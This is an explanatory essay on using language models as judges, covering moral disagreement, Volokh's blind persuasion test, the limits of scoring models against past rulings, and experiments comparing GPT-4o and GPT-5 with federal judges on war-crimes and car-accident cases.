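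The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result: every method of combining rankings of three or more options violates at least one of a few conditions that look reasonable, such as not letting a single voter dictate the outcome. Cycles don't always arise. If the models differed only in how severely they sentenced offenders, and each audience preferred whichever model came closest to its own ideal severity, one model would beat or tie each of the others. Cycles become possible when the models differ in several ways at once, as legal models probably would.

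### A technical problem?

Valvoda and colleagues list the moral dimension of law among the "technical challenges", which they expect progress in language processing to resolve or at least ease. They say the "inherent challenges" would remain even if a model performed legal tasks perfectly. These are the centralisation of power, the fragility of a system that depends on one piece of software, and the lack of anyone to hold accountable.

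Part of the moral problem is a technical challenge. The paper says that models learn about morality from a narrow range of situations, and that models trained on old cases lag behind social change. Better training could help with both. But no advance in language modelling will settle whether politicians should get 10% of the weight or 30%. That dispute would remain even with a perfect model, so by the paper's own definition it is an inherent challenge. The paper also recommends involving domain experts in developing a model's moral sense, but somebody would have to choose the experts, and choosing between bishops and criminologists also means deciding whose views get more weight.

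A good enough model might well persuade all four audiences when people disagree because they have misunderstood the facts or each other, and the weights would then no longer matter. It is harder to imagine a judgment on abortion that satisfies everyone, and a model that wrote one might simply be exceptionally persuasive.

### Disagreement, ignorance and the absence of an answer

People arguing about machine judges often confuse three claims: that people disagree about the right answer, that nobody knows the right answer, and that no right answer exists. If two witnesses to a crash disagree about whether the traffic light was green, the light still had some colour, and one of them may know which because they had a clear view. Moral disagreement can be like this too, as it was in 1850, when Americans disagreed bitterly about slavery and the abolitionists were right.

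Disagreement alone does not show that a moral question has no right answer. The philosopher J. L. Mackie offered a further argument in 1977. He thought that people's moral codes differ because their ways of life differ, and that this explains the variety better than supposing that everyone perceives the same moral facts, most of them badly. His argument is a serious one, but it depends on the rival explanations being worse, and some of them are quite good. People also disagree because they have different information, stand to gain from different answers, or reason carelessly. A dispute about long prison sentences, for instance, is partly a dispute about whether they deter crime. In some apparent disagreements, people are addressing different questions. Ely attacked the constitutional reasoning in *Roe*, for example, while a voter who defended the decision may have been talking about abortion.

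The three claims have different consequences for a legal model. If people merely disagree, some may have better reasons than others, and it is worth finding out who does. If nobody knows the answer, a court should want decisions that it can easily revise. If there is no answer, neither a model nor a human judge can get the moral question right or wrong. So someone who opposes machine judges because they would make moral mistakes cannot also hold that there are no moral truths.

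Valvoda and colleagues' argument requires only that people disagree and have no accepted way of settling their disagreement, so it doesn't need the third claim. They say that judges have a duty to reach "morally correct decisions", which presupposes that some decisions are correct. Their conclusion is compatible with Dworkin's view that hard cases nearly always have right answers, because they are arguing about whether anyone can establish what those answers are.

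### Nobody agreed on a metric for human judges either

Every step of Valvoda and colleagues' argument also applies to human judges. Litigants, politicians, professors and the public disagree about them too, and societies appoint them anyway. The law professor Eugene Volokh writes in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that we have to choose judges somehow, and that without an objective metric the best we can do is pick evaluators we trust and see who persuades them.

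This reply refutes the idea that nobody should install a judge whose moral quality they cannot measure. But human judges work within institutions that partly make up for the lack of a measure, which raises the question of whether those institutions would work for models too.

People cannot settle by argument whose approval should count most, so they rely on a procedure for appointing judges. The US President nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them. Many American states hold elections for judges, while England leaves most of the selection to an independent commission. Each arrangement in effect gives the audiences different weights, with elections favouring the public and commissions favouring professional opinion. Nobody has to prove the weights correct as long as people accept the procedure.

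To a surprising degree, people accept a court's authority even when they disapprove of its performance. The Marquette Law School Poll (2025) found in September that only 19% of Democrats approved of the Supreme Court's performance, but 92% thought a president must obey its rulings. Democrats had an obvious reason to say so while a Republican was president, but 80% of Republicans agreed. Support for the procedure itself is less secure than these figures suggest, since a Marquette Law School Poll (2026) survey in May found the public split 50–50 on whether to add more justices to the Court. These polls don't measure whether people would accept a machine's rulings in the same way, but experiments can test this.

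Appointment could work for models, and in one respect it might work better than it does for human judges. Nominees to the Supreme Court decline to say how they would rule in future cases, partly because they might feel bound by their answers. That concern does not apply to a program. Volokh suggests that senators could give it test cases and read its opinions before voting, or that advocacy groups could "interview" candidate programs in states that elect their judges.

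An appeal gives the loser a second opinion from different judges. They will catch some of the trial judge's mistakes because they have different backgrounds and blind spots, not because they have special access to moral truth. If the same model heard both the trial and the appeal, it would tend to repeat its mistakes, and Volokh wonders whether such an appeal would have any point. Valvoda and colleagues recommend keeping a diversity of adjudicators, human or machine, for much the same reason. A court system could use models from different developers at each level, though models trained on similar text may share blind spots.

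Removal is the crudest of the three. Congress can remove a federal judge only by impeachment, which it has used for corruption and other misconduct but hardly ever to punish an unpopular ruling. Most Americans seem content with that, since majorities opposed calls to impeach judges in a July 2025 Marquette Law School poll. State voters sometimes do remove judges over a ruling. After the Iowa Supreme Court unanimously legalised same-sex marriage in 2009, voters removed all three justices on the ballot the following year. Whether this held the justices accountable or punished them for doing their job properly depends on what one thinks of the ruling.

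Models would be far easier to remove than human judges. Volokh proposes replacing them every three years, since a program has no career to protect and so doesn't need life tenure. Valvoda and colleagues would reply that a machine still lacks the experience of having to live under the law it makes, which a human judge has and learns from.

The strongest reason for treating models differently from human judges is scale. Valvoda and colleagues count 3,174 judicial posts in England. If one of those judges has poor moral judgement, the damage is mostly limited to her own cases and whatever the appeal courts fail to correct. A single model used in every courtroom would make the same mistake everywhere, and without an agreed metric, people might take years to recognise it. Societies can tolerate not knowing how good each judge is partly because they have many judges. This is an argument for using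 several models or limiting what any one of them decides, and it would apply equally to letting one person decide every case in the country.

### Persuading a panel of experts

Volokh also proposes a test. He calls it the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. Around ten ordinary judges and one program write opinions on the same set of cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. If the program persuades the panel at least as often as the average judge does, it passes. It need not match the best judges, because the person it would replace is probably not one of them. (Volokh would test fact-finding separately, using staged cases in which the organisers know who is lying.)

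Volokh chooses persuasion over correctness because people disagree about what is fair, wise or correct, and even a single reader may find several answers defensible. A panel member only has to say whether the opinion convinced her that the result was right, which she can do without settling on a theory of justice. Volokh asks how she can sensibly call a program a bad judge if it keeps convincing her.

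The program would decide cases by the same standard. For each possible result *r*, it would write the most persuasive opinion it could, *M(r)*, and estimate how persuasive the panel would find it, *P(M(r))*. It would adopt the result whose opinion scored highest. In the cyclist's case, it would write one opinion in her favour and one in the driver's. If it rated hers seven and the driver's six, she would win.

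Valvoda and colleagues leave judges off their list of audiences, whereas Volokh's basic test gives retired judges all the weight. That choice makes the test workable, but people who disagreed about the weights can now disagree about who sits on the panel. Volokh acknowledges this. He expects programs with rival philosophies to win different tests, depending on the evaluators, and suggests that elected politicians might serve on the panel when the job is a seat on the Supreme Court. For questions like the one in *Roe*, he is open to an all-human council, chosen for moral qualities and wisdom, that could review the program's decisions. He points out that such cases are rare, and that about half of the Supreme Court's decisions in the years before he wrote were unanimous. His test is therefore most convincing for the large majority of cases, where competent evaluators would mostly agree, and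 he concedes that people may not want to delegate the hardest moral questions.

Volokh's test was a thought experiment in 2019, but researchers have since run something close to it on a simpler task. Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) reports that law professors compared answers to students' questions without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answers to their peers' 75% of the time, and flagged the AI's answers as misleading or harmful far less often. According to TaxProf Blog's *Salinas et al.: Law Professors Prefer AI over Peer Answers*, the researchers recruited sixteen professors and chose law because it depends on judgement and often lacks a single correct answer. Explaining contract law to a student is much easier than deciding a contested case, but a current model might well pass Volokh's test.

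A model could persuade the panel without being right, so it is less clear what a pass would prove. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and humans try to change people's views on British policy questions in text conversations. On a 100-point scale, AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. Its advantage seems to have come from writing more, with 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

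The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. When more of the claims were false, people were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

In Volokh's test, an expert's agreement is good evidence that an opinion is sound only if she would have rejected an unsound one. Suppose an ordinary judge and a brilliant writer each produce opinions that are sound half the time. The judge persuades the panel with 80% of her sound opinions and 30% of her unsound ones, so an opinion of hers that persuades the panel has a 73% chance of being sound. The writer persuades the panel with 95% of sound opinions and 85% of unsound ones. The writer would easily beat the judge in Volokh's test, but an opinion that persuaded the panel would have only a 53% chance of being sound, little better than the 50% chance it had before anyone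 read it.

Volokh responds to the worry about manipulation by pointing out that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled advocates. The persuasion experiments tested ordinary people taking online surveys, and AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among those who knew more about the issue, so judges might well be harder to sway. But legal experience does not fully protect them. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave a language model a simulated war-crimes appeal that had earlier been given to federal judges and students. Legally irrelevant sympathy for the defendant had swayed the judges but not the students. The program could also misjudge persuasiveness, since *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* found that AI judges responded to some features of arguments that the human graduates did not consider significant.

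To make the test harder to win by eloquence alone, the organisers could cap the length of opinions, check every factual claim and citation before the panel reads them, and attach the best available rebuttal to each opinion. They could also ask the panel again much later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An opinion that still convinced retired judges after that long would have merits beyond fluent writing, although a panel can also hold on to a shared mistake for decades, as most judges once did about interracial marriage.

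## Can past decisions serve as the answer key?

Courts have already decided millions of cases. Developers can avoid arguing about who sits on the panel by using these decisions as an *answer key*, the set of decisions they treat as correct when they score a model. Mahari and Lera note in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) that some researchers have proposed predicting judgments to help identify "correct" legal outcomes.

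### How outcome prediction works

Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, forecast decisions of the US Supreme Court. His method had four steps:

1. He collected about a thousand cases from 2010 onwards, with the lower court's decision, the written arguments and the transcript of the hearing.
2. He set aside the most recent term and hid its results from the model. Mixing the years at random would have let the model learn the Court's mood in the year he wanted to predict.
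3. He trained a language model on the earlier terms, so that it learned how each justice tends to vote.
4. He had it predict the hidden cases and counted how often it agreed with the Court.

The model got 46 of the 56 cases right, or 82%. In their 2017 study, Katz and colleagues got 70% right, though over nearly two centuries of cases. But the Court mostly takes cases in which it suspects the lower court made a mistake, so always guessing "reverse" would have got 41 of the 56 right, or 73%, five fewer than the model. The court analyst Adam Feldman points out that a rule like this can pick many winners without explaining much about the justices.

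Accuracy alone can make a model look better than it is, so researchers also use other measures. The Court upheld the lower court in 15 cases, and Stiglitz's model correctly predicted seven of them, so its *recall* for that result was 7/15, or 47%. It predicted that result nine times and was right seven times, so its *precision* was 7/9, or 78%. The *F1 score* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.58 here. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, results it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Stiglitz's model was fairly well calibrated, with an average error of about six percentage points on individual votes.

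A high score against past decisions can hide a serious weakness. In *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022) studied cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The best existing type of model had an F1 score of 0.75 on claims that succeeded but only 0.10 on claims that the judges rejected, slightly worse than random guessing. They suspect that judges usually reject a claim by explaining how it differs from earlier ones, and that differences are harder to learn than similarities. Their own model scored 0.24 on rejected claims. These models were small by today's standards, but larger models' scores can also mislead. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four leading language models on every case argued in the Supreme Court's 2025 term. Much of the models' accuracy in predicting individual justices'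 votes reflected the usual ideological split rather than analysis of the case.

### What agreement leaves out

Suppose a court has decided 100 cases, ten of them unjustly, and models are scored by how often they match its decisions. Model A copies the court every time and scores 100%. Model B reaches the just result every time and scores 90%. Model C copies the ten injustices and adds ten of its own, and it also scores 90%. A therefore ranks above B, and B ties with C, even though B decided every case justly and C decided twenty unjustly.

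A model can match the court's decisions most often in the cases where moral disagreement is sharpest. Stiglitz's model predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Supreme Court tends to release its most controversial rulings, but only 67% of those from the previous three months. He suggests that the June cases divide the justices along familiar lines. A model that has learned those lines can predict the vote without assessing which side has the better argument.

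Judges also disagree. The Court decided eight cases that term by five votes to four, and in each, one changed vote in the majority would have changed the answer key. Mahari and Lera found that judges' early-career citations capture personal idiosyncrasies that help to predict their judgments. These idiosyncrasies may matter less in routine cases. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) studied 102,721 American civil cases and found that the judge's identity added little to their model's predictions once it had the facts and the results of similar cases. They caution that those results may already reflect the judges' influence.

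Decided cases are also a selected sample. When both sides can see who would win, they often have little reason to pay for a trial, so the disputes that reach judgment are probably unusually doubtful. About a third of the cases in Lera and colleagues' sample settled, and many disputes end before anybody files a claim. If a settlement appeared in the court's files only as a dismissal, the researchers' method counted it as a loss for the plaintiff, so the answer key could list a cyclist whom the driver had paid in full as having lost.

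Hiding the result from the model is harder than it sounds. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) cites a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 actually predicted them. Many of the others gave the model text from the final judgment, which contained the verdict.

Deleting the verdict does not entirely solve this, because the "facts" in these datasets are often the judge's own account, written for the judgment. A judge who has found for the cyclist will probably dwell on the wet road and the fading light, while one who has found for the driver may describe how suddenly the cyclist pulled out. Either account hints at the verdict, and it also spares the model from deciding which witness to believe. Lera and colleagues avoided the problem by using only documents filed before the outcome,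 and controlled experiments can do so by giving judges and models the same file.

### The 16th and 17th of May 1954

In 1896, in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for black and white passengers. Courts relied on that ruling for decades to allow segregated schools. In 1954, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Court held unanimously that segregation in public schools violates the Constitution.

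Imagine a legal model from that time, trained on the case law since *Plessy*. Someone asks it whether a state may run separate schools for black and white children, and it answers that the state may, provided the schools are equal. On 16 May this answer agrees with the Supreme Court. On 17 May it does not, although nobody has touched the model. The score it deserved on each day depends on what the score is supposed to measure:

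| What the score measures | 16 May | 17 May |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Court's latest ruling | Right | Wrong |
| Forecast of the result in *Brown* | Wrong, but nobody can know yet | Wrong |
| Statement of the law, for a typical positivist | Right | Wrong |
| Statement of the law, for Dworkin | Wrong | Wrong |
| Moral judgement | Wrong | Wrong |

Segregating schoolchildren by race was as unjust on Sunday 16 May 1954 as it was the next day, when the Supreme Court ruled against it in Brown v. Board of Education. A model that approved of segregation would have been equally wrong as a moral judge on both days, but its agreement score would have collapsed overnight because the Court had changed its position. The score of a rival model that condemned segregation would have risen just as suddenly. A developer who chose between the two on 16 May by their agreement with precedent would have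 picked the model that approved of segregation.

The first model can be partly defended. The federal court in Kansas that first heard *Brown* found that segregation harmed black children, but ruled against them because it considered itself bound by *Plessy*. A model in that court's place might have been doing its job properly by giving the same answer. The answer would still have been unjust, which an agreement score does not measure.

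Thurgood Marshall, who led the legal campaign against segregated schools, was not sure that a majority of the justices would overrule *Plessy*, and Stiglitz thinks a predictive model would probably have forecast a loss. He worries that people who rely too heavily on such forecasts will settle or abandon the cases through which the law changes. *Brown* went ahead despite the doubts, but a confident prediction of defeat might have persuaded a family with less support not to sue.

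Developers could keep the answer key up to date. Valvoda and colleagues raise the problem of datasets that still contain decisions higher courts have since reversed, and correcting these would help. It would also fix the *Brown* example, but only because *Brown* was an improvement. With an updated key, *Dobbs* would have made a model that followed *Roe v. Wade* wrong overnight, and Americans are still divided over *Dobbs*. Developers who always update the key to match the newest ruling side with the newest court in every such dispute.

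### Verdicts and tumours

Developers of medical AI seem to face a similar problem when they score a program that reads scans against doctors' opinions, as they often do, but a biopsy can show that a doctor was mistaken because the tumour is there or not, whatever she thinks. In their paper on negative precedent, Valvoda and colleagues warn against thinking of a breach of the law in this way. They argue that the legal system is a human construct and that judges can "shift the truth". When the highest court rules that a careful driver would have slowed down, drivers in that position have a legal duty to slow down, partly because the court said so. Justice Robert Jackson made a related point in 1953 when he wrote that the Supreme Court's justices are "infallible only because we are final".

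If a model decided cases, its rulings would enter the record, and developers would score the next model against them. Any mistake that nobody corrected would become part of the answer key. Human judges could cause the same problem less directly by deferring to an algorithm's predictions, which would raise its measured accuracy without making it any better. Stiglitz reports that Chief Justice John Roberts worried in March 2026 that ruling against a confident algorithm might take "a great deal of courage".

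The contrast with medicine is only partial. A judge who finds that the van was doing 50 when it was doing 28 is as wrong as a doctor who misses a tumour. Trial judges also get the law wrong, which is why appeals exist. And some diagnoses, like legal rulings, depend on human decisions. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove homosexuality from its list of mental disorders, and a program that reproduced the old diagnoses would have gone from right to wrong, much as the *Plessy* model did.

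Valvoda and colleagues conclude that a machine should not replace a judge, because the validity of a legal decision rests "solely on the best intentions of the judge". This goes further than their argument supports. Judges with excellent intentions make bad decisions, which higher courts overturn. The comparison with a tumour shows that agreement with judges doesn't measure an independent fact. This means we can't use this kind of score to find out whether a machine would decide badly, but it doesn't show that a machine would.

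### Where agreement is still informative

Most cases are unlike *Brown*. If a model acquits a driver who did 34 in a 30 zone, and every court would have convicted him, the model is almost certainly wrong. Agreement with past decisions is therefore useful evidence in settled areas of law, at least for catching incompetence, but it is difficult to find out which areas are settled.

Dissent is an obvious but poor sign that a case was hard, because judges can agree on a case that could easily have gone the other way. Lera and colleagues cite work by the law professor Joshua Fischman showing that dissent rates do not reveal what share of cases are easy. Stiglitz's results also suggest this. His model correctly predicted 89% of the cases that split the justices six to three, but only 60% of those that split them seven to two and one of the six unanimous decisions to uphold a lower court.

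Calibrated forecasts are more promising. Lera and colleagues' model correctly predicted a win, a loss or a settlement 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing the most common result. When it gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, which happened in only about one filing in twenty, it was right 95–97% of the time. Injury claims like the cyclist's were the most predictable, while business, property and intellectual-property disputes were among the least.

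A case can be predictable without being legally easy. Many defendants in American state courts have no lawyer, and some never respond to the claim, so the plaintiff wins whether or not the claim was any good. A legally simple case may also look uncertain because a crucial document is missing from the file. It would therefore make sense to combine forecasts with a second source, such as judges' ratings of each case's difficulty, and to trust the answer key most where the two agree.

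Even then, an area of law can be settled and unjust. In 1927 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed Mississippi to exclude a Chinese American girl from a school for white children, and noted that courts had decided the same question many times. A good forecasting model would have predicted that result with high confidence, and the judges would presumably have rated the case as easy. To catch such cases, one would also have to ask what the losers object to. A driver caught speeding usually accepts that there should be a speed limit and disputes the radar reading or the size of the fine, whereas Black families in the segregated South objected to segregation itself.

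The most reliable answer keys may be for tasks much smaller than a whole judgment. Kapoor and colleagues recommend using AI where the right answer is clear and the model has all the relevant information. They give the example of a tool at the US Social Security Administration that checks draft decisions on benefits. It can flag a decision that refuses a claim without discussing one of the medical conditions the claimant listed, an omission that would almost certainly lead a higher court to send the case back. Anyone can check whether the tool is right by reading the claim and the decision, without having to judge whether the claimant deserves the money.

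## What happens when language models and human judges decide the same case?

Unlike court records, experiments can show how another judge would have decided the same case, or whether the same judge would have been kinder to a different defendant. Researchers write versions of a case that differ in a few details and assign them to judges at random. If the judges who read about a likeable defendant acquit more often than those who read about an unpleasant one, the defendant's character probably made the difference. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated two such experiments with language models, using almost the same files that American federal judges had read.

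### The general who expressed regret

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked 31 federal judges to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. The defendant is the highest-ranking general of a country bordering Bosnia during the wars of the 1990s. He has sent an armed group in Bosnia large quantities of ammunition and fuel, and had his own army keep paying officers who fight for it. The group shells civilians in a besieged town and massacres others in a United Nations safe area. Both sides accept that the general knew about the group's crimes. The trial court has sentenced him to 27 years in prison for aiding and abetting those crimes.

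The appeal depends solely on whether aiding and abetting a crime legally requires help that is "specifically directed" at that crime. The prosecution accepts that the general's help was not specifically directed at the crimes, so he goes free if the law requires this. The judges had 50 minutes to read the documents, decide, and write a short explanation.

Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the identity of the general. Some judges received a precedent that rejects the requirement and so favours conviction, while others received one that states it and so favours acquittal. The general was one of two men described in the study's *Online Appendix* (2026). Ante Horvat, a Croat, voices "deep regret at all bloodshed" and later helps to run a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, voices no regret and becomes chairman of the United Serbia Party. Neither man's character affects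 what aiding and abetting requires.

For *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn compared the judges with 91 elite American law students who had decided the same case. Posner and Saran then ran it 100 times on GPT-4o, OpenAI's most advanced model when they began, with 25 runs for each version. The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction:

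| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Horvat (sympathetic) | 40% (4 of 10) | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Vuković (unsympathetic) | 100% (7 of 7) | 92% | 96% |
| Acquittal | Horvat (sympathetic) | 83% (5 of 6) | 60% | 80% |
| Acquittal | Vuković (unsympathetic) | 88% (7 of 8) | 61% | 72% |

The judges upheld Vuković's conviction in 14 of 15 cases, but Horvat's in only 9 of 16. The students and GPT-4o treated the two generals alike and followed the precedent much more closely than the judges did. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the precedent to influence judges more than the defendant's character would.

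The model and the judges differed most, by 60 percentage points, when the precedent favoured convicting Horvat. Only ten judges saw that version, and if three more of them had upheld the conviction, the gap would have halved. Sympathy also cannot explain why Horvat did much worse with the judges when the precedent was on his side than when it was against him. Posner and Saran attribute this to the small sample.

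A larger study makes it less likely that the whole result was a fluke. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, gave the same case to 299 judges from seven countries, including the United States. Sympathy again swayed the judges, and precedent had a barely detectable effect. Some judges outside the United States received a much stronger precedent for acquittal, a disguised version of the real decision the researchers had modelled the case on.

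It is less clear that the judges were wrong to give the precedent so little weight. Posner and Saran point out that it was only *persuasive*, meaning that judges could depart from it with good reason. The decision for acquittal that the American judges read mentioned specific direction only briefly, and the point had not affected its result. The decision for conviction was more thorough, but the defence could reasonably argue that the case was different, because it concerned a commander who had helped his own army and had been at the scene of the crimes. In real life, the tribunal acquitted the general in 2013 because it required specific direction, and another of its panels rejected that requirement the following year.

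A formalist could therefore have defended either verdict, but not letting the verdict depend on which general was on trial. Given the same precedent, all seven judges who heard Vuković's appeal upheld his conviction, while six of the ten who heard Horvat's overturned his. This difference is better evidence that the judges departed from the law than their failure to follow the precedent is.

Posner and Saran consider whether Horvat's remorse could have been legally relevant, since a judge might take it as a sign that he lacked a guilty state of mind. That seems unlikely here, because the parties had agreed that both generals knew about the crimes, and no judge offered remorse as a reason. But remorse can properly reduce a sentence, and some judges may have thought 27 years too harsh for Horvat and let that affect the verdict. Horvat, unlike the other general, had also met with NATO to help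 enforce a no-fly zone against Serbian violations, which may have appealed to American judges for political reasons.

None of the written explanations mentioned sympathy, including those by judges whom it had apparently swayed. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for judges and 63% for students. It never mentioned policy, which students discussed in 63% of their explanations and judges in 16%. Three judges voted to acquit after writing explanations that supported conviction, and the researchers later corrected those votes. GPT-4o never contradicted itself in this way, but unlike the judges, it was not rushing to finish within an hour.

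GPT-4o was not perfectly consistent, either. When Posner and Saran later repeated the 100 runs with the same settings, 24 decisions came out differently. They also caution against treating 100 runs as equivalent to 100 judges. The runs are more like asking one judge the same question repeatedly, so they show how stable GPT-4o is but not how a varied group of machine judges would behave.

### Telling GPT-4o to judge like a human

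Across the four versions, GPT-4o's rates of upholding the conviction differed from the judges' by an average of 21 percentage points. Posner and Saran next tried to narrow this gap by making GPT-4o decide more like the judges.

The researchers first asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction, rather than to decide the case itself. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth, so changing the precedent or the defendant hardly affected its prediction. The average distance grew to 23 points.

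The researchers then told GPT-4o that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is and that it should do the same. The distance fell to 18 points, but only because GPT-4o had stopped responding to the precedent. It still did not favour Horvat. In its explanations, it often acknowledged his work for reconciliation and then dismissed it, in one case because it "does not negate his culpability".

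Legal philosophy did not help much either. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o Fuller's article about the cave explorers and asked how each of its five judges would decide Horvat's appeal, using the precedent for conviction. GPT-4o reasonably predicted that Truepenny and Keen would uphold the conviction, Foster and Handy would overturn it, and Tatting would be unable to decide. But when they told it to decide the case itself using each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time.

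When asked to judge as a legal realist, GPT-4o argued that requiring specific direction would make it hard to prosecute people who enable war crimes from a distance. Posner and Saran count this as a failure because the model used policy to justify the law, when a realist would depart from it. That seems too harsh, since a realist who cares about consequences could easily want to convict a man who knowingly armed the killers of civilians, whether or not he was sorry afterwards.

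In another attempt, GPT-4o played a legal scholar assessing whether the trial court had been right. It followed the precedent even more closely, but this time it treated the two generals differently. Posner and Saran say this brought it closer to the judges. By their description, however, GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the general was sympathetic, which is the opposite of what the judges did. Telling it that it was a subject in a social science experiment made no difference.

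People seem easier to steer than language models, at least towards formalism. Ori Katz, a researcher at Bar-Ilan University, tested 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners and found that sympathy influenced them less when he told them to focus on the plain meaning of the law.

Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o learned what they call the "official story" of judging, in which judges apply rules and do not make them. Judges tell the public this story, as Chief Justice Roberts did in 2005 when he compared judges to baseball umpires, and textbooks and judicial opinions repeat it. A model trained on these texts would learn how judges say they decide, which may not be how they actually decide. Training it on more opinions would not correct this, because judges who acquit a defendant out of sympathy don't say so in their opinions.

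This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o had clearly learned the unofficial story too, since it could predict how Foster and Handy would vote. Posner and Saran say that their conclusion would not apply to models trained with human feedback, but OpenAI had trained GPT-4o that way before they tested it. That training may have taught it to treat respect for the law as the safe answer, and in their second paper they suggest that guardrails set by developers could be responsible. The cause matters in practice because a developer can change the feedback much more easily than the world's legal texts.

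Posner and Saran reran the original experiment 14 times, using six other models and different settings. In 12 of the reruns, the model decided more like the students than like the judges. Both exceptions were runs of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the students than to the judges, but it still differed from the students by an average of 33 points, compared with about 60 for the judges. Since the newer models almost always upheld the conviction when the precedent favoured it, Gemini 3 Pro must have overturned nearly every conviction when the precedent favoured acquittal to differ by that much. The students did so only about 40% of the time. The precedent for acquittal contained little about specific direction, so a careful lawyer might think that Gemini 3 Pro followed it too readily.

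Some of the newer models did respond to the defendant's character. Meta's Llama 4 Scout favoured Horvat, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on him at one setting and treated the generals alike at another. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because it could not take in the whole file and worked from summaries. But they summarised only the trial judgment and the precedent. The details that made Horvat sympathetic were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word, so the models must differ for some other reason.

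### A crash in Kansas or Nebraska

A war-crimes appeal is an unusual case for an American judge, so Posner and Saran's second experiment uses a more ordinary one, a car accident dispute that Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave to federal judges in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. Beatrice Parker is terribly injured while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. An earlier judge has valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The 61 judges only have to decide which state's law applies.

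The experiment had a 2×2×2 design, which means that three details each took one of two values, giving eight versions:

- **The court.** A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened, which is a rule. A court in South Dakota applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the dispute, which is a standard. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived.
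- **The place.** Either the crash happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- **The sympathetic party.** Either Parker or Rodgers came across as more deserving, through details such as working as a paramedic instead of dealing drugs.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same files to GPT-5, with 25 runs for each version. The table counts the decisions that matched the legally correct answer, as Klerman and Spamann defined it:

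| Court | Correct answer | Judges | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas, capped damages | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska, full damages | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas, capped damages | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska, full damages | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| All versions | | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

The judges did barely better than chance, while GPT-5 made no mistakes. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party, which had been the most striking thing the judges did in the war-crimes case.

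The 52% is a little unfair to the judges because most of them received a South Dakota version, where they did worse, while GPT-5's runs were spread evenly across all eight versions. Weighting the versions equally raises the judges' score to 61%.

The judges followed the law in 77% of the Wyoming cases and 46% of the South Dakota ones. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that rules constrain judges more than standards do, because the two states' laws differ in content as well as form. Wyoming's rule calls for the law of the place where the accident happened, while South Dakota's standard points to the law of the place where the parties lived. A judge who found it natural to apply the law of the accident site would therefore seem to follow the law in Wyoming but not in South Dakota. Of the 61 judges, 36 applied the law of the accident site, though only 13 of the 61 had the Wyoming rule.

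Klerman and Spamann acknowledge this confound. To remove it, they would have needed a rule and a standard that pointed to the same state. In a 2021 draft, they reported "stronger evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but in the published version they describe the evidence as weak at best.

GPT-4.1's results show how misleading the comparison can be. The model matched the expected answer in every South Dakota case and in none of the Wyoming ones, apparently because it applied the law of the parties' home state regardless of what the court's own law required. The difference therefore doesn't show that standards constrain GPT-4.1 and rules do not.

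Posner and Saran also doubt that the judges in the South Dakota cases were wrong. Under the standard, judges consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it occurred, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. The official commentary says only that a shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship. One judge reasonably chose Kansas because the crash, the car rental and Parker's medical treatment had all been there. If the standard allows that choice, some of the judges' "errors" were legitimate disagreements, and GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota shows only that it decided those cases uniformly.

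That would leave the Wyoming cases as the only clear test, and only three of the 13 judges in those cases departed from the rule. Two of them avoided the cap by citing a public policy exception to the rule. So the evidence that judges disobey a clear rule comes from three people, some of whom thought they had a legal basis for their decisions.

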